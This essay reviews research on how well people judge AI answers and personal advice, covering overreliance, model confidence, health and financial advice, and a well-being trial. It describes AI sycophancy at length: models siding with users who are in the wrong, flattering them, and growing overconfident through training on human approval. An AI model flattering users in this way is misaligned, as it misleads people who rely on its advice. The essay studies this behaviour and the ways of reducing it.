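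Yazan and colleagues tested friendliness more narrowly by giving some participants a warm chatbot and others a neutral one. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The odds that a participant would accept a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. But participants who used it did not get significantly fewer of those questions right, so the practical harm is uncertain. The questions were also trivia, so the study did not cover chatbots that show friendliness by siding with the user, as one can when giving advice about a quarrel.

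### The cost of checking

People who accept a wrong answer without checking it may be making a sensible choice about effort. Suppose checking costs an amount c, and acting on an error costs L. With p as the model's accuracy and d as the share of errors the check would catch, checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p)dL > c

Suppose a bug in the sorting function would waste an hour, and running some tests takes two minutes. Using the earlier made-up rates for code, a 10 per cent chance of error and a 95 per cent chance of catching it, the tests save 5.7 minutes on average, so the user should run them. She could also spend an hour discussing the letter with a friend. If the advice has a 30 per cent chance of being bad and the friend would notice only a tenth of bad advice, the discussion is worthwhile only if a bad letter would do as much harm as losing more than 33 hours. She may care enough about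 her sister to have the discussion, but for most everyday questions such a check isn't worth the time.

The calculation is only as accurate as her estimate of p. If her tally of past advice has wrongly convinced her that the model is right 97 per cent of the time, she will think the discussion worthwhile only if a bad letter would lose her more than 333 hours. Her choice is sensible given that belief, so she can be saving effort and trusting the model too much at the same time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a fuller version of this choice, in which deeper checks take more effort and a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. In that model, a small change in circumstances can make a worker switch abruptly from one way of working to another.

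Experiments show that the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it. In five studies, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) had 731 people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers just as often whether or not the AI explained them. In harder mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI gave one. They also accepted fewer when the explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers paid more.

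These studies come close to varying checkability directly, because every maze had a right answer and the researchers changed how much work it took to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

Later research on language models fits this account. According to Blanchard and colleagues, citing sources makes people rely less on wrong answers, but explanations alone can make them rely more on both right and wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

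The effort of checking can't fully explain why people don't check, however. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button below the chatbot and used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. A correct answer earned only an extra ten pence, so not searching was reasonable, but for the same reward 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for every question, while 63 visited them for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general searched less. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to whether they searched. Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict better answers either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources were confusing.

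People may have some sense of when checking is beyond them. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, found that 86 per cent of 22 participants thought they could verify an AI's answers to simple problems and 68 per cent thought they could verify answers to difficult ones. But feeling able to judge an answer may have little to do with having checked it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 scientists' accounts of using AI to write code. About 53 per cent mentioned running the code, 3 per cent automated tests and 2 per cent review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable connection with the checks they reported and was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

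Each scientist described a single occasion from memory and may not have mentioned every check. Checking may also have been hard, because scientists often write programs to explore data or simulate things they can't observe, so they don't know in advance what the right result looks like. Such a program can run without errors and still give a wrong result, which leaves the scientist in much the same position as the user who has posted the letter.

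### Can the model tell?

If users can't tell which answers are wrong, they could ask the model how sure it is. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this with 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 96 per cent of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 94 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. This is far better than the 59 or 60 per cent that people managed in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. However, the two studies used different questions and models, and DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight.

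The models' stated confidence is less reliable than it looks. Rewording the question about the same answers changed it by between 4 and 8 points on average. Asking for the answer again is also a poor check, because for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions, even if a user asks for advice about her sister four times and gets the same advice each time.

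A model can also rank its answers well by how likely they are to be right and still be too confident in all of them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. That training, combined with the chat format, made the models more accurate but raised their calibration error by an average of about 16 points. This fits the worry that training on human approval rewards answers for sounding right. The researchers cite earlier work in which the preference models used in such training favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct.

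The researchers then gave each model a question with a proposed answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The effect varied a lot, and for the largest Llama model it was only about 2 to 11 points. Presenting the model's answer as the user's generally improved calibration, and anyone can try this by pasting an answer into a new conversation. It may work less well for advice, since a model may be inclined to praise the user's ideas.

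### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all these experiments used questions with known answers. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer, open-ended questions, and Meyer and colleagues say that theirs don't cover subjective advice. People might be better or worse at spotting bad advice than at spotting wrong answers. A user who asks for a letter to her sister could notice if it misdescribes their quarrel or strikes the wrong tone, whereas someone new to physics has little chance of spotting a bad physics answer. But the person learning physics can look up the answer later and learn to be more careful, which is harder to do with advice.

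People might also protect themselves by being more sceptical about subjects where errors are likely or hard to catch. Blanchard and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed had varied the subject to test this. A study of medical questions, for instance, would include no other subject for comparison.

Researchers could test this by showing people answers with the same error rate in several subjects and letting only some of the people check the answers. If the researchers kept the answer key to themselves, they could measure how much people trust answers that only others can check. The method would not work for the letter, which has no answer key.

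## How good is the personal advice that models give?

Researchers can also judge advice like the letter to the sister by asking people how good it looks, comparing it with what a profession recommends, or tracking how people do after following it. Most studies of models' advice measure how good it looks, because that takes only a questionnaire and a few minutes.

### How the advice reads

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the top-rated comment and another highly rated one on each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum for help with self-discipline. Raters who didn't know where the replies came from scored them on six qualities, such as clarity and likely effectiveness, and then ranked them. They preferred both models' replies to the best Reddit comment. The gap widened when the researchers asked them to imagine the poster following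 the advice for several months.

The paper calls these raters experts but concedes that "they may not technically be". The 161 raters, and another 49 in a second study, came from the recruitment site Prolific and said they worked as teachers, counsellors, personal trainers, human resources staff or in similar jobs. They probably give more advice than most people, but nobody checked whether they give it well. A recruitment consultant has no special knowledge of which reply will help a stranger get out of bed, so the ratings are closer to public opinion than to professional judgment.

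Raters scored GPT-4o's advice slightly higher than GPT-5's on nearly every quality, even though GPT-5 was newer and stronger on standard benchmarks. Advice may not have improved along with maths and coding, or the raters may have been unable to recognise the improvement.

The second study suggests that length helped the models. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise the top Reddit comments in two ways while keeping each commenter's message. In the first, the model found and filled gaps by itself. The comments grew from an average of 113 words to 317, and raters ranked them best overall, above revised versions of GPT-4o's own replies. In the second, the model had to follow suggestions from the first study's raters and stay near the original length. These comments averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer versions may also have contained better advice, but Steyvers and colleagues had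 found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without helping them spot errors.

### Do professionals see more faults?

If a model's advice looks good because readers miss its errors, professionals should rate it lower than laypeople do. Three studies showed both groups the same answers, some written by models and some by people, without saying which were which. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) used questions from a message board where licensed therapists answer the public. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026) used questions teenagers sent to a Norwegian government website. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) used questions patients asked doctors on a German website.

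| | Laypeople | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 150 users rated the models higher | 23 therapists rated the models higher |
| Skjuve and colleagues | 123 school pupils preferred ChatGPT | 31 professionals had no clear preference |
| Armbruster and colleagues | 64 patients rated ChatGPT higher | 15 specialist doctors rated ChatGPT higher |

The therapists rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama above those of other therapists, even on whether an answer was professionally acceptable, which fits poorly with the illusion hypothesis. The comparison may favour the models, because therapists replying to strangers on a message board may not do their best work, and the models wrote much more. It also measures only what a therapist can judge from the written answer.

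Only about a quarter of the same therapists would recommend a model to patients even for general information about mental health. For the kind of advice given in a therapy session, 4 per cent were somewhat likely to recommend one and 70 per cent were extremely unlikely to. They often mentioned the risk of incorrect or harmful content. Professional loyalty may explain some of their reluctance, but therapists also know that a well-written reply can be wrong for the client who receives it.

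In Norway, 52 per cent of the pupils recommended ChatGPT's answers and 19 per cent recommended the human ones. Among the professionals, 42 per cent recommended ChatGPT's answers and 35 per cent the human ones, but the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. About 84 per cent of the professionals described at least one problem, compared with 49 per cent of the pupils. One professional objected that an answer mentioned diagnoses, which a pupil might not recognise as a mistake. But the professionals found faults in the human answers too, and because they wrote for the website themselves, they may have been criticising answers for breaking its rules. The ChatGPT answers dated from May 2023, and models have changed a great deal since.

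The German study supports both the illusion hypothesis and its rival. Specialists gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 4.51 out of 5 for correctness, against 3.55 for the doctors on the website, and found potentially harmful advice less often in ChatGPT's answers. The patients who preferred ChatGPT were right, at least by the specialists' standard. But three specialists read each answer, and for 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers, at least one of the three thought the advice could do harm. The specialists rated those 16 less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59), while the patients rated them no lower. To spot one of the faults, a patient would have had to know that gallstones larger than three centimetres are more likely to cause cancer.

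The patients had judged the model well overall but could not tell which answers to avoid. Even the specialists seldom agreed on that, and two of the three flagged the same answer only once. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in an earlier experiment with an early model. Laypeople thought the answers that physicians had marked as less accurate were about as valid as doctors' answers.

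A more recent study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring the detection rate for replies about personal troubles. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Two clinically trained raters marked where a reply endorsed the poster's view of events or of other people, as opposed to comforting the poster. For example, a reply to the user with the silent sister might agree that the sister is being selfish. Groups of about three laypeople judged the same replies, and the researchers used each group's majority view. The laypeople noticed 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had found (60 per cent), and reported an endorsement in 14 per cent of the cases where both trained raters saw none.

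An endorsement may be correct, because the sister may really be selfish. The 60 per cent figure therefore isn't a detection rate for bad advice. But the laypeople had a checklist and were reading about strangers. A user reading about her own quarrel would probably notice less, because she has no checklist and already believes her side of it.

The trained raters weren't a firm standard either. Professionals notice more than laypeople do, but they don't always agree with each other about personal troubles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the raters' agreement was 0.80 on whether a reply was comforting but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the poster's view.

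### Advice about money

Economists agree more about saving. In their standard models, people do best by keeping their spending fairly steady over a lifetime, which means saving while they earn and drawing on those savings in retirement or in a bad year. Taha Choukhmane of MIT, Tim de Silva of Stanford and two colleagues used this as a benchmark for language models' advice.

MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 1,000 people to write the requests they would send to an AI adviser. The researchers created virtual people with different jobs, incomes and savings, and simulated their lives from age 22 to 90, including random misfortunes. At each stage, they sent ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the requests that real people in similar situations had written, and turned the replies into spending and investment decisions.

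The advice was mostly sound. The models told people to save during their working lives, put much of the money into diversified stock funds, and hold less in stocks after 45. Most of the virtual people over 30 built up useful savings, and many retired with more than a million dollars. Blumberg (2026) reports in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* that about 40 per cent of the people who had written the requests had less than $10,000. That comparison is generous to the models, since a virtual person never ignores advice. De Silva also isn't surprised that models favour saving, because so much of the text they learn from consists of complaints that people don't save enough.

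The models did worse when circumstances changed. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that they told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even when those people had savings. When stocks rose to a larger share of a portfolio than the owner intended, the models seldom recommended the usual remedy of selling some to restore the original mix. They also advised retirees to spend their savings too slowly, often because they relied on a rule of thumb about withdrawing 3 or 4 per cent a year.

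A user would struggle to notice the mistake about job loss. Suppose a woman with $20,000 in savings normally spends $3,000 a month and is out of work for four months. If she kept spending as usual, she would still have $8,000 left. If she follows a model's advice to halve her spending, she goes through four unpleasant months, finishes with $14,000, and probably thinks the advice was prudent. It would have been if she'd had reason to expect a much longer search. Without a benchmark to compare her choices with, she can't tell whether she was sensibly cautious or cut her spending too much.

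Advice also depends on what the user thinks to mention. When the researchers wrote requests with complete financial details and clear assumptions, the advice on saving and spending improved, but the advice on rebalancing didn't. Virtual people who followed the advice given to users who knew little about finance had nearly $50,000 less at age 60 than those who followed the advice given to users who knew a lot, even with the same income and investment returns. The gap was nearly $100,000 between users who had never asked AI about money and those who had. Someone who leaves out an important fact still gets a fluent answer, so she can't tell from the answer that it's wrong for her.

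Patients can leave out important facts too, and a test that gives a model the full list of symptoms won't show what happens when they do. The randomised trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is useful here because it compares the accuracy of models working alone with that of members of the public using them.

Even in finance, there is no accepted framework for how advice should vary between groups, according to Choukhmane. Requests written by women led to nearly $60,000 less wealth than requests written by men. About two thirds of the gap came from differences in what women and men wrote. The rest arose because the models recommended fewer stocks when the researchers labelled the same request as coming from a woman. The difference in recommendations could be prejudice learned from the training data, or a reasonable guess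 about how women's circumstances and preferences differ from men's. Advice about a quarrel between sisters is even harder to judge, because there is no accepted theory to start from.

### What happens to people who follow the advice

Researchers can study the results of advice without first deciding what good advice is. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of UK adults. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, while about one in nine, chosen at random, talked to it about a hobby or interest.

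Each person seeking advice used one of eight versions of the model, which differed in three settings. The model's instructions either stressed safety or barely mentioned it, and asked for either concrete steps or general advice. Half of the versions also received the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. About 95 per cent of participants reported two to three weeks later what they had done and how they felt.

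Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions from the model. Giving the model personal details raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and the other two settings made no reliable difference. People with the gravest problems followed the advice least often, but 62 per cent of them still said they had done so. When the advice had serious or lasting consequences, the share was also above 60 per cent. The figures for grave problems come from a small part of the sample, because the researchers couldn't assign people serious problems and most of the problems were fairly minor. Even so, there is little sign that people become much more careful when more is at stake.

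Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and work into one score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. Talking about hobbies had cheered people up, so the gap may partly reflect the hobby group's gain, although the paper describes it as a temporary reduction in well-being.

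By the second session the difference had disappeared. The advice groups were an estimated 0.02 points below the hobby group, with a plausible range from 0.07 below to 0.04 above. People who said they had followed the model's advice about a problem had improved by 0.11 points more than those who hadn't. But the same gap appeared in the hobby group, where it was 0.17 points, so it is weak evidence that advice about problems helped. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. The advice and hobby groups also gave similar answers when asked directly whether the advice they had followed made them feel better.

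The trial found little sign of harm. Between 6 and 8 per cent of people in each condition became clearly more depressed or anxious, and discussing a problem made this no more likely than discussing a hobby. A second model checked every message and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09 per cent of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have received at least one. But the filter was trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors, who agreed little about what was harmful (0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers discarded the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples. The low rate of harm therefore depends on a standard that many of the professionals didn't share, and it applies to people who weren't in crisis.

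### Reading the null result

Because people were assigned to groups at random, the hobby group shows how, on average, the others would have fared without discussing their problem with the model. People readily acted on the model's advice, but it brought them no lasting measurable benefit compared with the hobby group.

The advice may still have had some value. The hobby group also spent 20 minutes with a friendly and attentive model, and most of them acted on something it suggested. The trial didn't include a group that talked to a friend or counsellor, or a group that had no conversation, so it can't show whether talking to the model was better than talking to a person or to no one.

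A measure of general well-being can also miss the benefit of good advice on one problem. If the letter ended the quarrel, the user might be glad but sleep no better and like her job no more. If the sisters take three months to make up, a survey after three weeks will miss it. One short conversation may be too little to change anyone's life, whoever gives the advice. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so it can't show whether advice from its successors does people more good.

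In a longer experiment by Google DeepMind, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. People's views of the model's competence and usefulness changed more because of repeated use than because the model knew things about them. The researchers asked about closeness, reliance, sharing personal information and regret at having shared it. They didn't set out to test whether anyone's relationships improved, so the study leaves open how good the advice was.

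Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared a model's advice with people's, though for a much smaller decision. They told participants that they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the model as far more trustworthy than the human advisers and its advice as much better. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

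The human advisers had no special knowledge and wrote about 65 words each, compared with the model's 525, so the ratings don't show that models beat good human advisers. There is also no correct amount to give, so the donations can't show whose advice was better. They do show that people can admire advice without changing what they do. The amount people planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave afterwards.

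Some of the 75.6 per cent who told Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed GPT-4o's advice may also have already intended to do what it recommended. For example, a user who already meant to apologise to her sister could truthfully report following the model's advice if it recommended an apology.

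## Why do people trust advice that flatters them?

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with or approval of the user. A sycophantic model may recommend an apology because the user already planned to make one, or tell her she owes none because she didn't plan to. Sycophancy can last longer where nothing corrects it. If a model wrongly agrees that her sorting function works, she finds out when she runs it, but she may never find out if it wrongly agrees that it was fair to accuse her sister of never helping with their mother.

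In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term *social sycophancy* for approval of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. They describe it as "hard to verify against an external ground truth". It can even take the form of disagreement, as when a user says she thinks she did something wrong and the model flatters her by answering that she did what was right for her.

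Training on human approval can reward flattery for the same reason it can reward looking right. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on their short-term feedback, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. That flattery was obvious enough that the company's chief executive called it annoying, but milder flattery is harder to notice.

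### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice, and the second contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature. The third contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer of each of these posts to be in the wrong.

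When users asked for advice, people approved of the user's action 39 per cent of the time and the average model did so about 87 per cent of the time. Models sided with 51 per cent of the Reddit writers and approved of 47 per cent of the harmful acts. The study is best known for finding that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. That figure seems to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. If so, it understates the result for ordinary advice, where models approved more than twice as often as people.

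However, these rates leave out many cautious replies. For the requests for advice, the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and the median model's rate is based on 885 of them. Rates also varied widely between models. On the Reddit posts, The Decoder gives a range from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen.

A user can work out what a model's support is worth if she knows how readily it supports people who are in the wrong. Suppose half of the people who ask are in the right, and the model sides with 90 per cent of them. Both numbers are made up. If it also sides with a share *a* of those in the wrong, then

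chance that she was right, given that the model says so = 0.9 / (0.9 + a)

| Share of users in the wrong whom the model supports | Chance that a user it supports was right |
|---|---|
| 18% (Gemini) | 83% |
| 51% (average of the 11 models) | 64% |
| 79% (Qwen) | 53% |

She had a 50 per cent chance of being right before asking, so Qwen's support would give her almost no information. Criticism from a flattering model is stronger evidence. If the average model responded that she was wrong, there would be an 83 per cent chance that she was.

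### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels in which the Reddit forum had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a model set to either support or criticise them. The table compares people who received support with those who received criticism.

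| | Imagined quarrel, 804 people | Imagined quarrel, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether people thought a human or an AI had written it. Neither reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

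Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the supportive model 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. They often called it objective, fair or honest. This supports the illusion hypothesis, because in the imagined quarrels people rated the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict higher. But the advantage is modest, so flattery alone probably doesn't explain why people in other studies rated models' advice far above that of human advisers.

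The experiments had no neutral adviser, so some of the 25 per cent difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies for approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, did include one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a flattering model were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less likely to consider that person's point of view, than those who talked to a neutral model.

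No one knew who was really at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Some of the people the model criticised had probably behaved well, and an apology from them might have been a mistake. The live chat shows that a model's opinion can sway people, but not which group ended up nearer the truth. It also measured what people intended to do just after the chat. Such intentions may matter, since most people in the well-being trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had acted on a model's advice, but a user who intends to apologise may not do so.

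### Was the forum right?

The Reddit posts do have a verdict, but people can reasonably dispute it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge posts in which both the top Reddit comment and a model had blamed the writer. In 27 per cent of the ratings, the writer was judged not to be in the wrong. The human baseline of zero used by Cheng and colleagues is therefore too strict, and results from how they chose the posts. Against a baseline of 27 per cent, the average model still looks lenient, and Gemini looks a little harsh.

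*Science*, which published the study, later printed a critical letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questioned the study's human standard. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's objection that popular online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter each other.

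In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues answered that no single standard fits, because people use the same model as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had used the judgment of strangers with no stake in the quarrel as their standard, and their findings held up when the judges were paid online workers instead of forum users. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user as often as models do.

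A friend might well tell the user that her sister is being unreasonable, but the user knows the friend is on her side and can allow for that bias. She may, however, think of the model as a neutral outsider. In one of the experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

### Comfort, tact and trust

People may go back to a flattering model for comfort, without any illusion that its advice is better. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk to a flattering model, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice. In another of their experiments, people rated the flattering and neutral models about equally for practical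 advice and new perspectives.

Some of what looks like flattery is just tact. Isley and colleagues rewrote critical replies to acknowledge the writer's point of view while still saying that the writer was in the wrong. This raised people's ratings of human comments by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, and by 1.66 points among people who blamed the writer. It raised ratings of models' replies by only 0.13 points, probably because those were already tactful. In the live chat run by Cheng and colleagues, supportive replies were rated 0.46 points higher in quality than critical ones. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but tact may explain more of models' lead over Reddit comments than flattery does.

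Warning people about a model's flattery affects their trust in it more than their judgment of themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering model about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the model might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those people trusted the model slightly less, but the researchers found no reliable change in how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The estimates aren't precise enough to rule out a small benefit.

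Flattery seems to do less harm when decisions are more impersonal. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting earnings or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a model or decided straight away. The model was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning. If people had taken those points at face value, those with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart than people who hadn't talked to a model.

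Instead they ended up closer together, by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers told the model to be more supportive, the effect shrank, but people still moved no further apart than those who had used no model. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the rest of what the model says. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary version made people more accurate.

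This is good evidence against the idea that a flattering adviser always leaves people more extreme. It includes a no-AI comparison, which Cheng and colleagues lacked, and most of the choices involved real money. But few people have much pride at stake in a forecast of a made-up company's earnings. Someone who has just fallen out with her sister has a motive to believe a model that takes her side that she wouldn't have if it praised her choice of savings account.

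### Flattery in ordinary use

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how often flattery comes up in real conversations, which researchers can't learn from test messages they write themselves. The company randomly sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and used an automated classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been willing to push back, stick to its view, give only deserved praise and speak frankly.

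It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The two high rates fit the idea that flattery lasts where nothing corrects it, since users in either field seldom get clear evidence of whether the advice was good. It is also hard for both users and graders to judge how much agreement is too much in these fields.

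Anthropic points to pressure from users as one cause. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations in which the user pushed back, and in 9 per cent of the others. Users pushed back in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent elsewhere. But this extra pushback can't explain much of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. If six more conversations in every hundred include pushback, and each is 9 points more likely to contain sycophancy, the overall rate rises by only about half a point. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, most of the difference must come from something else, perhaps the one-sided stories.

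Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training its next models. The model in training wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. To test the result, Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user, as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and also less often on other kinds of guidance.

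Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models. Claude also did the grading, so the test may miss flattery that Claude would grade as reasonable, although staff checked a few grades by hand.

### Training without a right answer

A quarrel has no agreed right answer to train on, so *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's predictions of what the other people involved would think. For the letter, these might be the sister and the mother. The model writes several replies, then predicts whether each of these people, and the user, would find each reply acceptable. Training makes a reply more likely if all of them would accept it and less likely if any of them would reject it.

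In tests on small models, this training reduced the share of Reddit writers whom the model wrongly cleared, by the forum's standard, from 75.0 to 34.1 per cent. The researchers also gave the model each quarrel twice, once as told by each side. It cleared both narrators 62.9 per cent of the time before training and 26.6 per cent afterwards. This second test is useful for hard-to-check advice because it detects inconsistency without needing an agreed verdict, although a model that judged both sides blameless without flattering either would fail it too. The method can't supply facts the user leaves out, such as her sister's illness.

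### The newest models

Recent measurements differ on how much of the problem remains. Isley and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash the same conflicts in the writer's own words and in a neutral third-person version, then compared how much each model blamed the writer. On their scale, 0.5 means the choice of version made no difference on average, and a higher score means the model favoured whoever was asking. The three models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

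Asking for a gentler tone brought some of the bias back. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive to the writer's view, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When it wrote its reply first and then softened the wording, the score was 0.48.

Klem and Peters (2026) found much more flattery in slightly older models. Their paper, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, also gives a reason to doubt many earlier tests, because researchers usually send their questions through a programming interface for software developers, whereas most of the public uses an app or website. ChatGPT-5.3 told both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault 24 percentage points more often on its public website than through the programming interface. Over all four measures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also more sycophantic on their websites,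 though some of those measures count softened criticism, which may only be tact. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides less often on its website (43 per cent of the time) than through the programming interface (82 per cent).

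## What happens when first impressions are tested against results?

Unlike a letter to a sister, a research idea can get a clear result if somebody spends a few months carrying it out. Experts can judge the idea from its description, then judge it again once there are experiments. The difference between the two judgments measures how much the first one missed.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

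In an earlier study, experts rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether such ideas also led to better research. They recruited 43 researchers, let them choose topics they preferred, and gave each an idea at random without revealing its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from a model, and all proposed new ways of prompting language models, for example to make their answers more accurate or less biased.

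The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method itself. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of 10, before and after the experiments:

| | Model's ideas before | Model's ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
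|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

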